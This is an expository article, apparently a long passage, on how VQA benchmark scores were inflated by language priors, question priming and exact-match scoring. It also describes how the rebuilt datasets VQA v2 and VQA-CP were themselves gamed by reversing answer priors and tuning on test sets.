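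The same arithmetic means that programs can score above 83.30%, the score of people who saw the image. They can do this by reliably giving the majority's answer, without being any better at interpreting images. In the eight-to-two question, if each person is compared with the other nine, the eight who said "yes" get full marks and the two who said "no" get a third each. The people average 0.87, while a program that says "yes" gets 1.

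### The multiple-choice version

Agrawal and colleagues also offered a multiple-choice form of the test, with 18 options per question. The options are

- the most common of the ten human answers;
- three plausible answers, from people who saw the question but not the picture;
- the ten most popular answers in the dataset, such as "yes", "2" and "white";
- correct answers to other, random questions, to make up the number.

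The plausible answers were meant to force a system to use the picture. The popular ones hid the type of question, because "yes" and "no" appeared among the options even when the question was about a color. Many of the random options were useless, however, such as "scissors" and "mississippi and meade" for "What sport are they playing?"

Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, trained a small neural network on different parts of the data to test how much the answer options alone reveal the right answer. On VQA v1, which has 18 options per question, random choice scores 5.6%. The network scored 31.2% from the options alone, 58.0% with the question as well, and 64.6% when it also had the image. Always choosing "yes" scores 29.66%, so the options alone added little beyond that. On another dataset, Visual7W, the same kind of network scored 52.9% from the options alone,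 against 25% for random choice. Workers had invented the wrong options in Visual7W, and these were seldom right answers to other questions, so the network could learn to rule them out. Most wrong options in VQA v1 are right answers to other questions, which seems to have prevented this.

The plausible options were less effective at making the image necessary. If they had worked as intended, the network should have gained much more than 6.6 points from the image. They fell short partly because a yes/no question has only one sensible wrong option, and a system that has learned that "yes" is more common can choose between the two without the image.

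*Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) describes a system that takes the image, the question and one answer option at a time, and estimates whether they belong together. This fairly simple design scored 65.2%, compared with 63.1% for the best model in the 2015 paper. It was not far below much more elaborate systems, the best of which reached 69.9%. Kafle and Kanan object that such a system is not really doing the task, since nobody supplies a list of answers when a blind person asks what is in front of them.

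The multiple-choice form shows how much people lose to exact matching. In a sample of 3,000 questions, people scored 69.69% on those that were neither yes/no nor numerical when they wrote an answer, and 84.64% when they chose one. Some of the gain may come from options that clarified vague questions. But both forms used the same kind of people and pictures, so most of the points people lost in the written form were probably due to wording.

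### Asking with the picture in view

Workers saw the image while they wrote their questions, and people mostly ask about what they can see. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues noticed this effect in *Yin and Yang* (2015), a study of yes/no questions about the clip-art scenes, and Goyal, Khot and colleagues called it "visual priming bias" in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, who helped create VQA v1, worked on both studies.

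Goyal and colleagues give the example "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" People rarely ask this about a picture without a clock tower, so the question itself is good evidence that there is one. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87% on those questions.

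Priming can also favor "no". Among the clip-art questions, 22 begin with "Are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scores 98.18%. People take leaves for granted and mention them only when a tree is bare. Zhang and colleagues also built a program that answers each question with the most common training answer for its first four words. It scored 75.11% on the clip-art yes/no questions, compared with 68.67% for always answering "yes".

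Some of the regularities in the answers come from the pictures. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that start "What sport is", which must have a lot to do with the photographs that COCO's makers collected. The clip-art library has no rain or open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?", for example, is always "no". "2" makes up 26.04% of the answers to number questions, perhaps because people ask for a count more often when a picture shows a few of something than when it shows fifty.

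Priming is the hardest of these to remove, because workers normally write such questions while looking at the picture. More photographs of other sports would make "tennis" a less reliable guess, but a worker looking at a street without a clock tower still won't think to ask about one. Priming also makes the dataset less like the use that Agrawal and colleagues had in mind. Blind people ask before they know what the picture shows, so their questions can't give away the answer in this way.

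### What the average rewarded

The overall score is a plain average over questions, so the most common types dominate it. The table below combines the 2015 figures for seven types. The program is one of the paper's simpler models. It uses both the question and the image and scores 52.64% overall. The last column multiplies each type's share of the dataset by the gap between people and the program, which gives the points the program would gain overall if it matched people on that type.

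| Question begins | Share of questions (%) | Votes that it needs commonsense (%) | People's score | Program's score | Points to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is | 13.84 | 27.52 | 73.68 | 34.28 | 5.5 |
| How many | 10.28 | 15.93 | 86.32 | 40.33 | 4.7 |
| What color | 8.98 | 13.22 | 86.06 | 43.53 | 3.8 |
| Is the | 10.16 | 30.30 | 95.67 | 69.87 | 2.6 |
| Is this | 8.26 | 45.32 | 95.43 | 70.79 | 2.0 |
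| Where | 2.90 | 36.51 | 43.56 | 23.49 | 0.6 |
| Why | 1.20 | 73.56 | 21.50 | 13.94 | 0.1 |

Questions about naming things, counting and colors accounted for 14 of the 31 points between the program's accuracy and people's, so a team that wanted to climb the leaderboard had good reason to work on them. "Why" questions accounted for only a tenth of a point. Even on "Why" questions alone, a program with perfect human common sense would have gained less than eight points, because people's own answers scored so badly under exact matching.

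Kafle and Kanan similarly calculated that improving by 15% on questions beginning with "Is" and "Are" would raise the overall score by 5%, while the same improvement on "Why" and "Where" questions would raise it by 0.6%. Perfect answers to every "Why" and "Where" question would add at most 4.1%, their share of the dataset. They point out that a good idea can therefore go unnoticed in the overall score. For instance, a method that breaks a question into steps may help a lot with questions about where things are in relation to each other but hardly change the average.

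They propose scoring each type of question separately and averaging the results, so that "Why" counts as much as "What color". This would correct the weights, but with exact matching it would also give much more influence to the questions that the formula scores least accurately. The weights and the formula would have to change together, and a formula that can score reasons fairly is much harder to write than min(n/3, 1).

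### The four test sets

To safeguard the contest as a whole, Agrawal and colleagues split the test images into four parts: test-dev for trial runs, test-standard for the leaderboard, test-challenge for choosing the winners, and test-reserve, which was kept secret.

The split was well suited to catching teams that tuned their systems to the leaderboard. Choosing a model by its test-dev score seems to have caused little overfitting in the organizers' own case, since their best model scored 57.75% on test-dev and 58.16% on test-standard.

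But the reserve could only expose a system that had learned something peculiar to the public questions. All four parts came from the same photo collection, and workers wrote all the questions under the same instructions, with the picture in view. A system that had learned to answer "tennis" to "What sport is this?" and "yes" to questions starting with "Do you see a" would do about as well on the secret questions as on the public ones, so the organizers would see no reason to investigate.

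## How models scored well without seeing the image

The best model in the 2015 VQA paper scored 57.75%. A version that Agrawal and colleagues trained without images scored 50.39%. The images therefore added about seven points, mostly on one kind of question.

### How an early model worked

The best model has four parts:

1. A question encoder turns the question into a list of 1,024 numbers. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that takes in the words one at a time and updates a running summary after each.
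2. An image encoder turns the photograph into another list of 1,024 numbers. It relies on VGGNet, a network already trained to classify photographs by the object in them, and takes the 4,096 numbers that VGGNet computes just before it names the object. A further layer shrinks these to 1,024.
3. A fusion step multiplies the two lists together, number by number, to give a single list.
4. A classifier, which is a small neural network, turns that list into a probability for each of the 1,000 most common answers in the data . The model outputs the most probable one.

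Training does not require the model to use the image. If the wording of a question already makes the right answer likely, the error is small, so training does little to make the model connect the answer to the image.

The image encoder also has a built-in limit, because it produces the same summary of the whole photograph for every question. A large dog in the foreground will affect the summary a lot, but a small clock on the back wall may hardly affect it.

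Other details had little effect on the score. Joining the two lists end to end instead of multiplying them lowered it by about one point, and letting the model choose from 2,000 answers instead of 1,000 raised it by 0.4 points.

### Taking the image away

The blind model has the same question encoder as the full model and a classifier, but no image encoder. The table compares the two models. The last column shows each question type's gain multiplied by that type's share of the questions.

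| Type of answer | Share of questions (%) | Blind model | Full model | Gain from the image | Points added overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38.37 | 78.41 | 80.50 | 2.09 | 0.8 |
| Number | 12.31 | 34.68 | 36.77 | 2.09 | 0.3 |
| Other | 49.32 | 30.03 | 43.08 | 13.05 | 6.4 |

The gains by question type add up to 7.5 points instead of the actual 7.36, probably because the share of each type comes from the training questions and the scores come from test questions. About 86% of the gain comes from the "other" questions, which ask for things like objects, colors, places and activities. On the remaining half of the dataset, seeing the image raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

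Agrawal and colleagues also tried a program that checks only how a question begins and gives the most common answer for that type of question. On number questions it scored 35.77%, higher than the blind model and only one point below the full model. On yes/no questions it scored 71.03%, barely more than always answering "yes" (70.81%). The blind model scored 78.41% on these questions, and its lead of about seven points probably comes from words later in the question, such as "clock tower", which people rarely mention unless the image shows one.

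Agrawal and colleagues also compared scores with and without the image, grouped by the question's opening words, using a simpler model that ignores most of the word order. Adding the image lowered the score on "Is the" questions from 70.76% to 69.87% and on "How many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%. It helped a lot on questions about the scene as a whole, raising the score on "What sport" questions from 37.96% to 81.12% and on "What animal" questions from 23.12% to 59.70%. But these two types together make up only 1.34% of the questions, so these gains added about half a point to the overall score.

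People need the image to answer counting questions well: those who saw it scored 86.32% on "How many" questions, and those who didn't scored 30.45%. The image encoder, however, seems to have supplied little that was useful for counting. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the simpler model a caption written by a person instead of the image, it scored 47.52% on "How many" questions, higher than with the image or with the question alone. Its overall score was 54.70%, against 52.64% with the image. The caption test used a different set of questions, so small differences mean little. Still, one sentence written by a person seems to have been at least as useful to the model as VGGNet's 4,096 numbers. The small gap between the blind and full models in 2015 therefore had two causes, strong language priors and weak vision, and the overall scores don't separate them.

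### Why the blind model beat people

People who answered the questions without the images scored 40.81%, almost ten points less than the blind model. The model scored higher on every type of answer, by 10.8 points on yes/no answers, 8.9 on numbers and 8.8 on other answers.

The model had trained on about 370,000 questions with their answers, while the people had only their general knowledge and were not told which answers were common. Someone guessing how many umbrellas are in an unseen photograph would not know that "2" is the right answer to 39% of "How many" questions, a figure that Goyal and colleagues calculated later. The model could also learn how the workers usually worded their answers, which matters when only an exact match counts.

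Two other 2015 papers also found that models without images outscored people without images. *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2015) used the earlier dataset of indoor scenes. Its language-only model scored 17.15%, compared with 7.34% for people without images and 19.43% for its best model with images. On a smaller version of the dataset, one of its models did better without the images (32.32%) than with them (29.27%), although that test had only 297 questions. *Visual7W* (2015), which introduced a multiple-choice dataset of the same name, reports 46.2% for a model without images and 35.3% for people without images, compared with 25% for guessing. It attributes the model's higher score to having learned the typical answers from the training set, while the people had no training.

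Malinowski and colleagues judged their blind model more charitably. They found many of its answers plausible and thought the answers resembled common sense. A blind model can learn facts about the world that could be useful elsewhere, such as that beds are usually in bedrooms, but it can also learn facts about one project, such as that its workers often asked about things that came in twos.

One way to tell these apart is to test a blind model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, as Jabri and colleagues did in 2016. Without images, their model scored 58.5% on Visual7W when trained on that dataset and 41.1% when trained on VQA v1. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept a little under half of its advantage over guessing when trained on VQA v1. It had probably learned some of each, although the datasets also differ in their kinds of questions and in how people wrote the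 wrong options, which would lower the second score too.

Adding the image improved the score of the model transferred from VQA v1 to Visual7W by 12.7 points, compared with 8.6 for the model trained on Visual7W. This makes sense if the image helps more when a model's guesses about the answers are less reliable.

The 2015 test with people could not have revealed the problem, because people who answer a few questions don't learn how often each answer occurs across the dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, make the general point that people check examples one by one, while a model can find patterns that appear only across thousands of them. Agrawal and colleagues did publish the blind scores, called them surprisingly good, and suggested that the model was exploiting "subtle statistical priors".

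### Simple models that kept up with complicated ones

By December 2015, several groups had published elaborate models for VQA v1. *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2015) presented a simpler one that takes about ten lines of code. The model ignores the order of the words in the question, so it treats "Is the dog on the man?" and "Is the man on the dog?" as the same question. It joins the numbers representing the words to those from an image network, then uses a single layer to score each of 5,216 answers.

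The simple model scored 55.89% on the leaderboard questions. Three models with more complicated designs scored 54.06%, 55.10% and 55.98%, and the best model in the comparison scored 57.36%. The 2015 VQA paper had tried nearly the same design and got 52.64% on the debugging questions, where the new version got 55.72%. Careful training, a different image network and a longer list of answers therefore added about three points, nearly as much as the spread between the rival models. That makes it hard to attribute a two-point lead to a better idea about reasoning.

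The last layer only adds, so Zhou and colleagues could split each answer's score into a part from the words and a part from the image. For a photograph with the question "what are they doing", "playing wii" had the highest score from the words alone, 10.62. With the image included, the model correctly answered "playing baseball", which scored 8.66 from the words and 2.01 from the image. In this kind of model, the words narrow the choice to a few plausible answers with similar scores, and a small contribution from the image can then decide between them.

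Sometimes the image contributes too little to change the answer. For another photograph, the image alone pointed to "baseball", "batting" and "glove". Asked "what are people doing", the model still ranked "flying kites" (12.86) above "playing baseball" (12.38), because the question's words gave kites a lead of about two points and the image offset only about one and a half.

A deeper weakness of the design is that the image adds the same amount to an answer's score whatever the question is. If a photograph contains a red car and a brown dog, it raises the score of "red" equally for "What color is the car?" and "What color is the dog?" The model cannot use the question to decide what to look for in the image, yet it came within 1.5 points of the best model it was compared with.

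Jabri and colleagues, whose fairly simple model did well on the multiple-choice version of VQA v1, made a similar case on Visual7W. Their model scored 67.1% there, compared with 62.2% for the best earlier one. They then compared it with its blind version on different kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Blind | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 55 | 56 |
| Color and shape | 52 | 57 |
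| Position ("left", "behind") | 50 | 55 |
| "Why" | 64 | 68 |
| Actions ("doing") | 63 | 77 |

The figures are approximate percentages. Accuracy on counting questions barely improved, as in VQA v1, and only accuracy on questions about actions improved a lot. The model tended to answer with the most noticeable color in the photograph and to miss the colors of small objects. It also did well on "Why" questions without the image, since it could guess, for example, that the ground is white because of snow and not sand.

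Jabri and colleagues offered two explanations for why simple models kept up, and thought both might be true. The leading models might have been the ones that best exploited the biases in the data, or all the models of the time might have been unsuited to the task and so limited to about the same score. The researchers also mentioned that in some of their experiments, a model that seemed better when they examined its answers scored lower because it captured the biases less well. If that happened often, the leaderboard would have steered teams away from some of the better ideas.

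### Changing the question and the picture

A blind model shows what can be answered from a question's wording alone, but a model that sees the image might reach its answers differently. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined three models that were given the image: the best model from the 2015 paper, a 2016 model with attention (a mechanism that gives some parts of the image more weight depending on the question), and the winner of the 2016 contest, which also used attention.

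Researchers gave models only the first part of each question and checked whether the models' answers already matched their answers to the whole question. The researchers also took the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 different images and counted how often a model gave the same answer for every image.

| | 2015 model | Attention model | 2016 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the validation questions (%) | 54.13 | 57.02 | 60.36 |
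| Questions with the final answer already settled halfway through (%) | 40 | 49 | 45 |
| Questions with the same answer for at least half the images (%) | 56 | 42 | 40 |

With only the first half of each question, the models kept 67% to 74% of their accuracy. In one example, the 2015 model answered "2" after reading only "How many", and still answered "2" after reading the full question, "How many different directions are the benches facing?" The most common human answer was "3", but "2" scored 0.9, so three of the ten people must have given it. When asked whether there was a tram to the west of the people, the model settled on "yes" after three words and got full marks, although the most common human answer was "no".

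A model can sometimes reasonably settle on an answer before reading the whole question. Given "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the model correctly answers "grass" from the word "surface" onward. The rest of the question adds little, because the photograph presumably has one obvious surface. The result is more worrying for yes/no questions, where the attention model settled on an answer after the first few words and was already as accurate as with the full question.

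When the image is changed, a model that gives the same answer to half the images may be ignoring them, or the answer may be right for half of them. Green is correct for nearly every copy of "What color are the trees?", so a perfect system would also repeat its answer. The study does not report how often human answers repeat across images, which a fair comparison would need. On questions where a model gave the same answer to just over half the images, its accuracy was above its overall average, at 56% for the 2015 model, 60% for the attention model and 73% for the contest winner. One such question is "What covers the ground?", which people seem to have asked only when the answer was snow.

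A third test measured how far each test question and image were from the most similar ones in training. The two weaker models did worse on less familiar examples (the correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.4), but there was no significant effect for the contest winner. All three did worse when the right answer differed from the answers to similar training questions, with correlations of −0.62, −0.62 and −0.47. For example, the training data had orange traffic cones, and the 2015 model failed on a photograph of green ones, even though the color green had appeared many times in training.

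Agrawal, Batra and Parikh also found that, for the first two models, adding the question to the image changed the answers about 40% more often than adding the image to the question. They pointed out that the models had done what training is meant to make them do, which is capture the statistics of the dataset.

Kafle and Kanan ran a harsher test of the 2016 winner. They used existing labels to identify which photographs contained a person, then asked "Is there a person in the picture?" and two variants of it, with "yes" correct exactly half the time. The system scored 47% on the 115,542 questions, slightly worse than chance, compared with 83% on the yes/no questions in VQA v1. Kafle and Kanan thought the cause was biased training data rather than an inability to learn the task. They also asked about the sport in a photograph in three ways. The system scored 86.4% on "What sport are they playing?",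 78% on "What are they playing?", and 33.6% on "What are they doing?" Some of the last drop may be due to the wording, since "playing" is a reasonable answer to the third question. But the photographs were the same each time, so the system depended on the word "sport" to narrow the possible answers.

### What a blind score can and cannot show

The 2015 paper's blind models scored between 48.09% and 50.39%, so a model can score at least 50.39% without the image. A better blind model might find more patterns and score higher.

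The blind model reached 87% of the full model's score, but this ratio can mislead because both scores include points that any program gets for answering "yes". *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of how training affects newer models, subtracts the score for guessing from both numbers before dividing. If the 29.66% score of the "yes" program serves as the floor, this gives (50.39 − 29.66) / (57.75 − 29.66), or 0.74, so the blind model still kept about three quarters of what the full model achieved beyond that floor. For today's models, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that images added anywhere from 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the test.

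A high blind score also doesn't prove that the full model relies on the same cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which covers tests of whether a model can find another system's mistakes, distinguishes between showing that a cue exists and showing that a model uses it. Two models can each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly, one by recognizing what is in the picture and the other by following the wording. Telling them apart requires changing the picture while keeping the question, as Kafle and Kanan did in effect with their balanced questions about people.

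A low blind score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with sentence pairs, where a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They replaced each first sentence with the name of the right answer, and included each second sentence three times, once with each answer. A model given only the second sentence can do no better than chance, but one given both can score 100% by copying the first. They found a milder version of this problem in the real data, where a model given only the second sentence scored 70.10%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which should be useless on its own, raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had seemed too hard for shortcuts.

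A blind model also cannot reveal shortcuts that use the image, such as answering "tennis" whenever there is a tennis court. Such shortcuts may account for a good deal of the 43-point gain on "What sport" questions. Beating both a blind model and an image-only model doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a system can do that by adding up separate hints from the words and the picture, as Zhou and colleagues' model does. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) tested whether models were doing more than this on seven other tasks that combine images and text. It replaced the best models' predictions with the closest ones that simple adding could produce, and accuracy dropped noticeably in only one case.

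## How the dataset was rebuilt, and how the rebuilt versions were gamed

In 2015 Zhang and colleagues rebuilt part of VQA v1 so that the same question was asked about two similar pictures with different answers. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong. They started with the yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, because a worker can change one thing in such a scene and leave the rest as it was. For example, a worker can change the answer to "Is a cloud covering the sun?" from "yes" to "no" by dragging the sun into open sky.

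The workers had to change each scene as little as possible, trying facial expressions and poses first, then moving objects, and adding or removing objects only if nothing else worked. The question still had to make sense afterwards, so a worker changing the answer to "Is the woman sitting on a couch?" could not delete the woman. The workers gave up on 2,137 of 17,760 scenes because the clip-art library lacked what they needed, such as rain.

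The table below gives scores on the balanced questions and on a harder version of the test, in which a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both scenes in a pair. One of the two models with vision uses a summary of the whole scene, and the other focuses on the objects the question mentions.

| Model | Balanced questions, trained on original data | Balanced questions, trained on balanced data | Both scenes right, trained on original data | Both scenes right, trained on balanced data |
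|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 63.85 | 63.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind | 65.98 | 63.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole scene | 65.89 | 71.03 | 3.20 | 23.13 |
| Relevant objects | 68.08 | 74.65 | 9.84 | 34.73 |

The blind model had scored 78.90% on the original questions. On the balanced ones it did about as well as always answering "no", which scores well over half only because answers get partial credit on questions where people disagree.

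Tossing a coin for each scene would get both right 25% of the time. After training on the original questions, even the better model with vision managed only 9.84%, presumably because it usually gave the same answer to both scenes. Training on the balanced questions raised this to 34.73%. The model's design was the same, so much of its earlier failure to use the picture came from the training data. On the original questions, however, the model scored 79.20% after the original training but only 72.80% after the balanced training, which had not taught it the answers that usually go with each wording.

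### Pairs of photographs: VQA v2

Workers could not edit photographs in this way, so Goyal and colleagues looked for existing photographs that would change the answer. For each question in VQA v1:

1. They used VGGNet's image features to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original.
2. A worker saw these 24 photographs with the question and its answer. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, or chose "not possible".
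3. Ten other workers answered the question about the chosen photograph.

The result was VQA v2, with about 1.1 million combinations of question and image, almost twice as many as in v1.

Workers chose "not possible" for 22% of the questions, often because the question was about something small that none of the similar photographs contained. In other cases the alternative answer was rare, as with "What color is the banana?", which required a banana that was not yellow. For about another 9%, the ten new workers gave the same answer as before, because the person who picked the photograph had made a mistake or people disagreed. So roughly seven in ten of the original questions gained a partner image with a different answer.

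Balancing the answers over the whole dataset, for instance by making "yes" and "no" equally common, would have been simpler but would not have worked, because a question's wording could still have predicted its answer. In v1, "yes" is nearly always right for questions beginning "Is there a clock", while "no" is right for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing".

The rebuilt dataset had to make the answer more uncertain to someone who knew only the question's wording. Goyal and colleagues measured this uncertainty with entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each possible answer. If 98% of answers are "yes" and 2% are "no", the entropy is 0.14 bits, and if they split evenly it is 1 bit. Averaged over question types, the entropy of the answers was 56% higher in v2 than in v1.

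The researchers then tested existing models on the validation questions, which are meant for trial runs, including MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling), the winner of the 2016 contest.

| Model | Trained on v1, tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |
| Attention model | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
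| Best model of 2015 | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Blind | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |

Every trained model lost between six and seven points on v2. The losses were largest on yes/no questions, where MCB fell from 81.20% to 70.40%.

Training on v2 recovered about 80% of the accuracy MCB had lost, but the new training set was also twice as large. When Goyal and colleagues used only half of it, about as much data as in v1, MCB gained 1.86 points. The other half added 3.06 more, so the extra data helped more than the balance did. The balance did make the image matter more, as MCB's lead over the blind model was about 12 points on v1 and about 16 on v2.

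The pairs can also be scored more strictly, by counting how often a model answers correctly for both images. The attention model did so in 13.5% of pairs after training on v1 and 17.7% after training on v2. It gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs after v1 and 49.4% after v2, although people gave different answers for the two.

Goyal and colleagues also hoped that the new dataset would separate good model designs from bad ones. In the 2016 contest, which used v1, the top four entries were within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions but 7.03 points apart on questions that were neither yes/no nor numerical. Goyal and colleagues thought language priors had led very different models to score about the same on the yes/no questions.

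### Why guessing still paid on VQA v2

The blind model scored 43.01% on v2 after training on it, only about five points less than its score on v1. One reason is the incomplete pairing. Of every 100 original questions, about 22 have no partner, and in about seven of the 78 pairs both images have the same answer. A blind model that knew the best answer to each question could get the 22 single items right, the 14 items in the matching pairs, and half of the 142 items in the remaining pairs. That is 107 out of 178, or about 60%, even without partial credit. No blind model knows this much, but the calculation shows that v2 was far from making the image necessary.

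Another reason is that pairing gives a question two answers without making all answers equally likely. Two photographs for "What sport is this?" might show tennis and baseball, but few pairs will show curling. Goyal and colleagues found that "baseball" and "tennis" together made up a smaller share of answers to "What sport" questions in v2 than before, with "baseball" slightly ahead, but both remained good guesses.

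Guesses learned from the training questions also work on the test questions, because the answers follow the same patterns in both. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) measured this with a program that gives the most common training answer for each type of question. It scored 35.13% on v1 and 32.06% on v2, so the balancing lowered its score by only about three points.

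### VQA-CP: changing the answers between training and test

Agrawal and colleagues therefore left the questions and images alone and changed which ones were for training and which for testing. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made one version from each of the two VQA datasets. They could use only the old training and validation questions, since the answers to the official test questions are secret. The procedure was as follows:

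1. Put the training and validation questions together and sort them into groups with the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" goes with "What color is the plate?" and "white", but a black dog goes into a different group.
2. Go through the groups one by one, and put each into the test set unless it is already in the training set.
3. After each step, list the words from the openings and answers of the test groups that have not yet appeared in the training set. Find the unassigned group that covers most of them, and put it into the training set.
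4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the data, and put all the remaining groups into the training set.

The third step keeps the test from depending on words missing from the training questions. Excluding words like "is" and "the", 99% of the words in VQA-CP v2's test questions also occur in its training questions. But no group is in both sets. If the questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" are in the training set, none are in the test set, so the right answer to a test question never occurs with the same opening words in training.

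All the models that Agrawal and colleagues tested did much worse on the new split. In the table, the "modular network" model breaks a question into steps and runs a small network for each, and the "stacked attention" model searches the image twice for the relevant part.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Blind | 43.01 | 15.95 |
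| Best model of 2015 | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Modular network | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| Stacked attention | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The program in the first row should score zero on VQA-CP, and scores slightly higher only because people sometimes disagree about an answer. The modular network and the stacked attention model swapped ranks, which suggests that small differences on the ordinary leaderboard reflected how well each model had learned the priors.

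How far accuracy fell depended heavily on the kind of question. MCB dropped from 51.76% to 40.57% on questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical, but from 77.91% to 41.01% on yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. In the first version of the split, the usual answer to questions starting "Is there a" is "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so a model that has learned this prior does worse on them than one that guesses at random.

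*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a 2025 survey of tests for models that handle images and text, says these performance drops "directly reveal" the extent of shortcut learning. This seems too strong. A person who had seen thousands of examples in which the answer to "Is there a" was "no" would also lean towards "no" when the picture was unclear, and outside VQA-CP that guess would usually be right. Agrawal and colleagues themselves wanted future models to fall back on such knowledge, for instance that the sky is usually blue, when the models could not see well enough. The drops are good evidence that the models relied on priors, but weaker evidence of how much the models could see.

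### A model designed not to guess

Agrawal and colleagues also built a model called GVQA, for "grounded visual question answering". An ordinary model learns which answers go with which questions and images, so it can learn to answer that a plate is white without using the image. GVQA uses separate steps to decide what to look for in the image and what kind of answer to give.

To answer "What color is the dog?", the model first removes the opening words, "What color is the". One part uses the remaining word, "dog", to find the dog in the image and list what it recognizes there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another part receives the whole question but not the image, and predicts only that the answer should be a color. A last part combines the two and answers "black". For a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", the model uses a simple grammatical rule to pick out "shorts",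 then checks whether it recognizes shorts in the relevant part of the image.

On VQA-CP v2, GVQA scored 31.30%, compared with 24.96% for the stacked attention model it was based on. On VQA-CP v1 the gain was about twelve points. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions. On VQA-CP v2, accuracy on these rose from 38.35% to 57.99%, while accuracy on questions neither yes/no nor numerical rose only from 21.74% to 22.14%. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the rule that picks out "shorts" with an ordinary trained network, the gain on VQA-CP v1 nearly disappeared.

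GVQA scored lower than the stacked attention model on the ordinary datasets, by 4.74 points on v1 and 3.78 on v2, as expected, since priors still help there. It also scored lower than MCB overall on VQA-CP v2. Still, the separation is a sensible design, and it made the model's mistakes easier to trace. The other methods that soon appeared for VQA-CP were often much less principled.

### Answering backwards

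By 2020 the best published scores on VQA-CP v2 were above 50%. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined how researchers had reached them. An out-of-distribution test is one whose examples differ systematically from the training data. It should show whether a model has learned something that holds in unfamiliar conditions. They identified three practices that defeated this purpose:

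- Most methods relied on knowing how the split had been made. For each type of question, answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and the other way round.
- VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers had used the test set to choose their settings and decide when to stop training.
- To show that a method still worked under ordinary conditions, researchers trained a new copy of the model on VQA v2. This gives the score of a different model.

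They demonstrated the first problem with a program that guesses at random. It records how often each answer follows each of 65 question openings in the training data, then picks each answer with probability proportional to the inverse of its frequency. If 80% of the training answers to some opening are "yes" and 20% are "no", the weights are 1/0.8 for "yes" and 1/0.2 for "no", so the program says "no" 80% of the time.

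This program looks at neither the image nor the rest of the question. On the VQA-CP v2 test set, it scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, while the best published results in the comparison were 72.78% and 31.12%. It scored almost nothing on the remaining questions because they have too many possible answers, but its overall score was 31.81%, slightly higher than GVQA's.

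A second trick worked on an ordinary trained model. Teney and colleagues discarded the model's highest-scoring answer and used the second-highest, which raised accuracy on the yes/no test questions from 42.98% to 82.44%.

To measure how much such tricks lower accuracy when the answer patterns match those in training, they set aside 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions. The model that gave its second-choice answer scored 30.90% on these, compared with 64.73% for the unmodified model.

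Their third method was closer to the published ones. During training they also showed the model each question with a random, unrelated image, and penalized it for giving the right answer anyway, since it could only have guessed. With the penalty strength that gave the best overall test score, the model reached 55.37%, above every published method in their comparison, but its accuracy on the 8,000 held-out questions fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. When they retrained on VQA v2 instead, as other researchers did, the loss appeared to be only 2.69 points, because answers in VQA v2 are more evenly distributed and the method has less skew to reverse.

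Tuning on the test set made reversal likely. A researcher who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best test score will tend to keep the one that reverses the training answers most effectively. This was not necessarily deliberate, and Teney had himself worked on some of the methods in the comparison.

Teney and colleagues present the episode as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. VQA-CP stopped measuring whether models used the image once people worked to raise the score by other means.

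Some of the improvement was real. On questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical, where reversal does little, a mild penalty for guessing raised the test score from 43.95% to 45.99% but lowered the score on held-out questions of the same kind by 2.26 points. The two-point gain is much smaller than the gain of about sixteen points suggested by the overall score.

### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

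Some methods seemed safer from this criticism because they used extra information from people. HINT and SCR trained models to be more sensitive to the image regions that people considered relevant. They identified these regions from written explanations or from records of an earlier study, in which volunteers uncovered parts of blurred photographs to answer questions. The two methods raised scores on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points, apparently because the models were now relying on the right regions.

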